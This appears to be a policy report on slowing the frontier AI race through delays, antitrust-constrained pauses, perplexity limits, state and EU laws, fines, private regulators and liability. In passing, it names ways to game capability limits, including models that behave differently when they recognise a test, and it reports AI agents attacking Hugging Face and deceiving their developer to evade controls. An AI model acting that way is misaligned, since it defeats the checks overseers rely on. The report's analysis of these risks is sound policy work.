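Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay. But Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Anthropic continues smaller-scale work on the model and expects to recover part of the lost time. Anthropic has used the delay mainly for security. It has moved dozens of specialists to security projects and is moving more than 100 others, has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and has built isolated computing environments to protect its models.

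Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month", and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Yet according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus also says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival that reads this has little reason to rely on Anthropic's restraint after January.

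Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors already knew about the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise isn't evidence that investors reward restraint.

### Whether rivals followed

In early December it was still too soon to expect a response to Anthropic's delay. The September essay had been out longer, but it had no visible effect on Google's releases. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and claimed first place on a coding index for the last one. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

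Anthropic kept releasing models too. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the share listing. OpenAI's training had evidently resumed by mid-November, when it let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far. By late November its published scores covered GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Musk expressed support in three words but made no commitment. It is unclear whether Meta or xAI developed models any more slowly from October on.

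Releases are an imperfect guide to pace, though. A model released in October had probably finished most of its training before Amodei wrote his essay, and a company can slow its research for months while it sells what it already has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm that is willing to slow down goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Google may therefore still be willing to slow down later, but its releases give rivals no reason to count on that.

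The companies were also slowing down from a much faster pace. METR estimated in November, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic now needs six months for progress that used to take 12, a six-week delay would extend that to about seven and a half months. Safety researchers would still have much less time for the same amount of progress than they had in 2025.

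### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Conditional promises like this can produce cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies may break the law if they turn this one into a contract.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could classify it as a restriction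 of output.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of triple the loss, and state lawsuits that a friendly federal government could not stop.

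The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | What holds the companies to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
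| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor | The contract with the auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | The agreement and its penalties | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

The duties to notify rivals, submit to checks and accept penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. The companies therefore cannot jointly strengthen deterrence, by raising either the chance of detecting a defector or the sanction for defecting, without increasing their own legal exposure. They are legally freer to watch one another and adjust their speed separately, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do.

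Holland & Knight explain that existing law only partly protects cooperation on safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the venture has notified the authorities. Companies that pool their safety research could use this protection, but an agreement that each will do less capabilities research is hardly a joint venture. Holland & Knight expect courts to look much more favourably on companies that invest jointly in safety and set their development timelines independently.

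A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considered such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### The waiver and the standards body

Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety, according to Business Today. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said no waiver was necessary. The two companies may have had different kinds of coordination in mind. Lehane was talking about OpenAI's discussions with Anthropic and Google, which appear to have been about safety rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wanted limits on the rate of progress, and he wrote that some of this coordination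 would need government mediation or a waiver. On Felstead's analysis, Amodei is right to expect legal trouble with such limits, while Lehane's position is easier to defend for shared tests and standards.

Fear of the law can deter companies from even useful cooperation that is probably legal, such as joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would address part of this problem by letting companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Companies could more easily warn a rival about an incident like the one in July, but the bill does not cover agreements on speed.

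Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He accused the companies of asking for barriers to entry, which he called "moat digging" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a waiver would let a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

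An August post on X, archived by The Code, gives the opposite view, describing Anthropic's preferred form of pacing as a limit on only the very best models, which would hurt the leading companies and let those behind catch up. This is a good answer to the fear that pacing would keep newcomers out, but a weaker one to the fear of a cartel. Leaders that slow down together keep their positions relative to one another, spend less on training, and can sell their current models for longer. Their customers wait longer for the better models that competition would have brought. A joint limit benefits the public only if the danger it avoids outweighs that loss, and companies that profit from the limit are poor judges of whether it does.

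Whether a limit protects incumbents also depends on its details. A rule that applies only above a very high level of capability doesn't affect small developers. If every developer had to undergo expensive tests and audits, a company with billions in revenue could afford them more easily than a small one.

The three companies have so far taken the legally safer course of discussing a standards body. Their talks go back to a proposal that Hassabis published in July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. He wanted a body with federal oversight, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. By late September the companies planned to start the body without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic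 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic provisionally called their planned safety body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李's Chinese summary of the plans, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it would support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The listed tasks do not include limiting the speed of development, and such a body, like an audit, would do little to reduce the gain from being first. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although these developers could be brought in later if they built a sufficiently capable model.

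### Perplexity as a speed limit

Companies that want to limit their speed, whether by contract or by law, have to agree on what to measure. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed an unusually precise measure. In it, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggests tracking how well each new base model predicts text. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet had the other kinds of training that make it into a product.

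A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let p be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test text,

and perplexity is e raised to that average. If a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

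OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The last two columns of the table assume the published scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
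| OpenAI model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they achieve a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He wants this soon because AI may make major discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not define the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

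OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing the scores, and Microsoft quickly responded by testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and publishing the result. Anthropic had not published its scores when thezvi wrote about the proposal. He suggests that securities law may be one reason, since a newly listed company faces lawsuits if it publishes important figures that were missing from its prospectus. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led a rival to follow, but only in publishing a number, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay.

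If companies published common scores during training instead of months later, rivals would notice a secret advance sooner. The models of the race suggest that earlier notice helps only companies that have agreed on a limit or can match one another's speed.

### How to get round a limit

Companies normally want their models to score well on tests. But under a perplexity limit, a company that wants to continue has a reason to make its model look worse, and several ways to do it.

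The simplest way is to change how the model divides text. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 12-byte passage, and −ln of that probability is 3. They predict the passage equally well, but the log-perplexity is 1 for a model that divides it into three tokens and 0.75 for one that divides it into four. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that excelled at mathematics. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which gives both models the same score.

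A company can also influence the score through its choice of training data. If the test text is code, the company could leave most code out of pretraining and train the model on it later. An outside body could make this harder by choosing the test texts and keeping them secret, especially if they covered many subjects.

Progress that the score misses entirely is harder to deal with. Pachocki admits that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, either. Close to that floor, a tiny improvement may bring a large jump in ability, so a limit that looks cautious could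 be far too loose.

The other measures under discussion have gaps as well:

| Measure | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Find methods that achieve more with the same computing power |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Choose easy tests, or train a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| A wait before a new model helps with research | Use the previous model, or describe the research as safety work |
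| The start date of pretraining | Announce a late date, or do much of the work in smaller experiments first |

Better methods already account for a large part of recent progress, so a limit on computing power alone would restrain progress less every year. Anthropic's 14-day wait also has a limited effect. If the company trained a frontier model every four months, it would lose the new model's help for about 12 per cent of the time, and it could use the older model in the meantime. A wait of 90 days, the longest that Amodei wants Congress to require before any extension, would cover about three quarters of the cycle. Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment research from its own rule, and it decides which projects qualify.

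Developers could close many of these gaps by combining several measures and letting embedded evaluators run the tests on saved versions of each model. They would have to agree on definitions, thresholds, inspections and the consequences of a breach. Without a statute or a waiver, each term they agreed on would also be evidence in an antitrust case.

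## Laws that fine and audit developers and deployers

A legislature can require every developer to accept duties that rivals cannot safely agree on among themselves. It can also fine any company that breaks them, and a large enough fine makes cooperation the dominant strategy. By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at the most capable models, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

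### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, and can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

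The American laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble it, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds that the only prominent difference is Illinois's audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states.

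California passed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of outside assessment, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The table's Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and its entries for the two new California laws come from CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
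|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and loss of market access | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | A state office, with no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
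| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | An independent auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | None for developers. A state agency must arrange to designate "independent verification organizations" | Those organisations, if a developer volunteers | None for developers | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency has until 1 January 2028 |
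| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and stay independent | The same state agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Signed, with registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in New York's law or California's transparency law. The audit requirement applies to developers that had revenue above $500 million the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, while the public and the state receive a redacted report.

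These rules prevent the most obvious kind of dependence, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Illinois has not adopted the random assignment, central payment or back-checks that made audits reliable in Gujarat.

The auditor also has to use a standard the developer wrote. The Illinois law lists the topics a framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of using a model internally, but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can reduce its risk of a breach by promising the state very little.

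The law does more to expose problems. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

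### What the fines would deter

Three per cent of a year's sales is 0.03 × 365, or about 11 days of sales. Suppose that a company skips safety work to release a model T days before its rivals, and that its sales are higher by a share u for as long as the lead lasts. It gains u × T days of sales. If the chance of detection is p, it can expect to lose at most 11 × p days of sales to the fine, so the fine deters only leads of up to

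T = 11 × p/u days.

| Chance of detection | Sales rise by 10% | Sales rise by 50% | Sales double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 50% | 55 days | 11 days | 5 days |
| 100% | 110 days | 22 days | 11 days |

The table treats all the extra sales as profit. If the company keeps only half of that money after costs, the fine can deter a lead twice as long. But the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover, so a company whose sales have since tripled would pay less than four days' worth of its current sales.

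A lead of 90 days is a realistic gap between American frontier developers. If that lead raises sales by 10 per cent, it is worth nine days of sales, and the maximum fine deters a violation only if the chance of detection is at least 82 per cent. If it raises sales by 50 per cent, even certain detection is not enough. A company that expects a short lead to become permanent stands to gain far more than the table shows.

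The American fines are tiny by comparison. Anthropic's sales averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois equals about 16 minutes of those sales, and the maximum for a later violation equals about 48 minutes. Illinois would have to prove 18 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each to cancel the $50 million gain from early release in the first section's example. Companies may still comply to protect their reputations, or because a published violation can help people who sue them for harm.

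Losing access to a market can cost a company much more than a fine. Suppose the EU accounts for a fifth of a company's sales and all of those sales depend on one model. If the company cannot sell the model there, its lost sales exceed the maximum fine after 55 days and reach a fifth of annual sales after a year. The loss also grows with the value of the model, whereas the fine depends on last year's turnover. If the company gained a lead by breaking the rules, it cannot use that lead in the EU while it is shut out, and its rivals can catch up there.

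However, the company can still sell the model elsewhere and use it to develop the next one. The Commission would also take the model away from European businesses that rely on it. Companies may therefore doubt that it would use this power against a popular model, which would make the threat less of a deterrent.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Lawmakers also have to decide whom to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how putting the duty on the deployer can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Lawmakers may favor this option because a deployer that adapts a model for hospitals, for example, knows more about patients than the developer does.

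In this model, a developer first invests in a technology's performance and safety. A deployer then adds to both and sells the result, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's technology, the finished product, or both. The penalties are strict enough that nobody sells below the minimum.

In a simple version, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 8 of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x². Without any rule, each company adds 2 units, because adding any more would cost it more than the 4 per unit it receives. The product then has 4 units of safety, and each company's profit from them is 4 × 4 − 2² = 12.

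| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Deployer's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Product must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Product must reach 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | −5 |
| Developer's model must reach 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Model must reach 4 and product 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

The second row shows how the rule can backfire. Without a rule, the deployer adds 2 units of safety however much the developer has added, so any safety the developer leaves out is missing from the product. If the law requires the product to reach 3.5, the deployer must make up any shortfall, so the developer can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue. In this example, a floor below 3 has no effect because the developer still earns more by investing as before. A floor between 3 and 4 lowers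 safety.

A floor above 4 cannot lower total safety, since the product must be safer than it would have been without a rule. But if only the deployer has to meet the floor, the developer still adds no safety. The deployer in the third row loses money on safety and keeps the product only if it earns enough from the product's performance. If the floor is too high, the deployer may abandon the product.

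Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. This holds if spending on safety lowers the cost of performance, leaves it unchanged, or raises it slightly, up to a limit they calculate. A weak rule can backfire even when it covers both companies. In the example, requiring 1 unit from the developer and 3.5 in the product again reduces the total to 3.5. Rules that apply only to the developer never backfire in their model.

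In the last row, stronger rules on both companies double the level of safety and raise each company's profit from 12 to 16. The companies did not choose this outcome on their own because each pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, with regulation committing both sides. The developer can invest more because it knows the deployer must contribute too.

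This result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. When the harm falls on people other than customers, the companies have less reason to welcome a strict rule. The model also has only one developer, so it explains free-riding between a developer and its deployers but not racing between rival developers. Deployers also cannot correct every fault. For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that no deployer had yet received.

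The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois put their duties on developers, which is the safer choice in this model. Regulation is more likely to backfire when a government sets modest rules for hospitals, banks or employers that use AI and expects them to make up for what the developer left undone.

### Private regulators and how to pay them

A government that wants to set a strict minimum standard needs to know how high to set it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), written by the head of Anthropic, explains that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when they are hard to control. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported transparency laws instead of binding safety standards.

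In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper by Askell and colleagues, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different approach. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods of oversight, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

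Companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so it matters how regulators are paid. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, warn against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies will probably learn how thorough each regulator is and adapt to it. If they behave safely under a thorough regulator and cut corners under a lax one, the thorough regulator pays for inspections but finds no violations and earns no bounty. It ends up worse off than the lax regulator, which also finds nothing but spends less on inspections.

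Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have found.

| Payment | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million for each violation caught | −$2 million | 0 |
| $5 million unless the government finds a missed violation (50% chance) | $3 million | $2.5 million |

With these numbers, thorough work pays better only if the government has more than a 40 per cent chance of discovering what a lax regulator missed. The government can leave most inspections to private firms, but it must be able to check some of their work itself, as Gujarat's back-checks did.

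The first version of California's SB 813 came close to a regulatory market. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the body whose requirements were easiest to meet.

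Lawmakers removed the presumption. The law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the final version as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It gives developers no legal benefit for taking part. Careful developers may take part to impress customers, but careless ones can stay away.

AB 1405 gives auditors a reason to follow its rules, because those that break them can be removed from the register and lose future income. But lawmakers weakened the bill's rule on conflicts of interest. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to its official digest, bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company afterwards still has a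 reason to be lenient.

### Amodei's five principles

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse their release if they failed safety tests. In November he set out five principles for a federal law. The table lists them as reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and its last column relates each principle to the deterrence condition.

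| Principle | What developers would face | Effect on defection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reviews whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and a duty to report serious incidents | Raises the chance of detection |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and a regulator that can block release, training or internal use | Raises the chance of detection and can remove the gain |
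| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervision | Raises the chance of detection |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors | Reduces the gain from automating research first |
| Pacing | A ban on training or deploying models above set levels of capability until safety has improved to match | Reduces the gain from speed |

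The rules would apply only to frontier companies. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt from it. The agency would also set the capability levels. Amodei prefers such levels to a cap on computing power but gives no figures for them.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait delays the speedup that a new model brings to research on the next one. Suppose building the next model takes 240 days of research with the current model's help, and the new model would make this research k times faster. With a 90-day wait, the company does the first 90 days of work at the old speed and only the rest at the new speed.

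| Speed-up from the new model (k) | Time to the next model without a wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 days | 165 days |
| 10 | 24 days | 105 days |
| 100 | 2.4 days | 91.5 days |

The wait adds 45 days when AI doubles the speed of research, and it prevents successive models from arriving days apart if AI becomes far faster. It does not prevent development from accelerating beyond today's pace. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI raised this objection, telling TechCrunch that the waiting periods are "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams (2026). The agency could address his objection by using its power to extend the wait, but only if it recognised the danger in time.

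Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that it would. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so a system that judges models one by one could give companies official approval while they carry on dangerously. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that standards for self-improving AI matter, but it opposed imposing them in early 2026 out of scepticism that policymakers could design them well. If both criticisms are right, the choice is between a rule that needs little judgement, such as a fixed wait or a ban, and no rule.

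Thezvi supports the call for audited risk reports but does not see how to specify them so that a reluctant company could not game them. Gaming matters less if the regulator can block a model's release, though the regulator may rely on the same report to decide whether to block it.

### Who writes the rules

Amodei's proposal also raises suspicions of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei, who has a plan to align AI, has none to align the officials who could switch it off.

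The Illinois case partly supports the worry about influence. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, the Daily Herald reports. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that private citizens cannot sue under the law. A law with small fines and a late start is easy for companies to support, though they may also prefer common rules because these bind their rivals.

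The complaint that such rules shut out newcomers is weaker in Illinois, where companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. But this also means that a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model without being audited.

Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted, he says, was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in his essay, where he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Bullock says an easy test would be to write the strong bill the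 essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that somebody could easily modify to reach the human level.

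The penalties are much harsher than those in the state laws. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this means dissolving the company and permanently ending its business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Unlike a fine, prison also deters people whose company could not pay for the damage it causes. But sanctions have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, as Stigler argued, so penalties this severe would be a mistake for small breaches.

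A ban would remove American companies' reward for building superintelligence, since none of them could lawfully develop or sell it. It would still need inspectors, because the potential gain from a secret project could be very large. It would also need a clearer definition of what it prohibits. Some systems already outperform people at many tasks, and companies and the agency could argue for years over what counts as a "broad range".

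Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump has also resisted more government oversight.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. American law cannot stop a foreign developer from training a model in its own country, but it can restrict what the developer sells in the United States and which chips it can buy. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls, but their pause would begin before any treaty existed.

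Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply if every country agreed to stop. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mainly about foreign rivals, and a treaty could settle it. If not, they disagree about whether stopping is in anyone's interest, and no change to the incentives would resolve that.

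## Liability, insurance and taxes on risk

A ban works only if officials can define what it forbids. Liability leaves them less to define, because a company may build what it likes but must pay for the harm it causes. Taxes and insurance work similarly, except that the company pays before anything goes wrong. These measures slow a race only if the cost falls on the company that takes the risk, so a disaster that hits every company alike may not slow any of them down.

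### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

Finance theorists treat an investment that a company can postpone as an option. The more uncertain the outcome, the more it usually pays to wait. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why this doesn't hold back the developers of AGI, and models the last stage of a race between two players. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

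leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following by

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

If S = 0.2, π = 0.7, V = 100 and I = 10, the leader's expected payoff before disaster losses is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 46, and the follower's is 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. Both companies bear the same expected disaster loss, 0.3D, so the leader's advantage is 32 whether D is 50 or 5 million. If D is 200, the leader can expect −14 and the follower −46, so this is another race that companies run at an expected loss.

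Now suppose that the leader alone must pay an extra amount X after a disaster. It expects to pay 0.3X, which cancels the advantage of 32 when X is about 107. In general, the liability needed is

X = ((1 − 2S)πV − I)/(1 − π).

| Change to the example | Leader's advantage | Liability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 107 |
| The follower's share rises from 20% to 30% | 18 | 60 |
| The winner takes everything | 60 | 200 |
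| The prize doubles to 200 | 74 | 247 |
| The chance of a safe system falls from 70% to 50% | 20 | 40 |

This formula does not include D, so a court that set liability equal to the damage might charge the leader far too little or far more than necessary. The required liability rises with the prize, which may grow quickly. A liability of 107 stops the race while the prize is worth 100, but leading becomes attractive again as soon as the prize is worth more.

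Tan therefore aims for a liability that deters deployment until it is good for the two players combined. If D is 200, that happens once the prize exceeds 186. The leader's liability would have to be 227 in the example, or 400 if the winner takes everything. Tan calls this the double liability rule, because the leader then bears the damage to both players, which is twice D. An earlier draft, *The Suicide Region*, had a different threshold, which fell to zero when the winner took everything. That can't be right, since the pressure to lead is greatest then.

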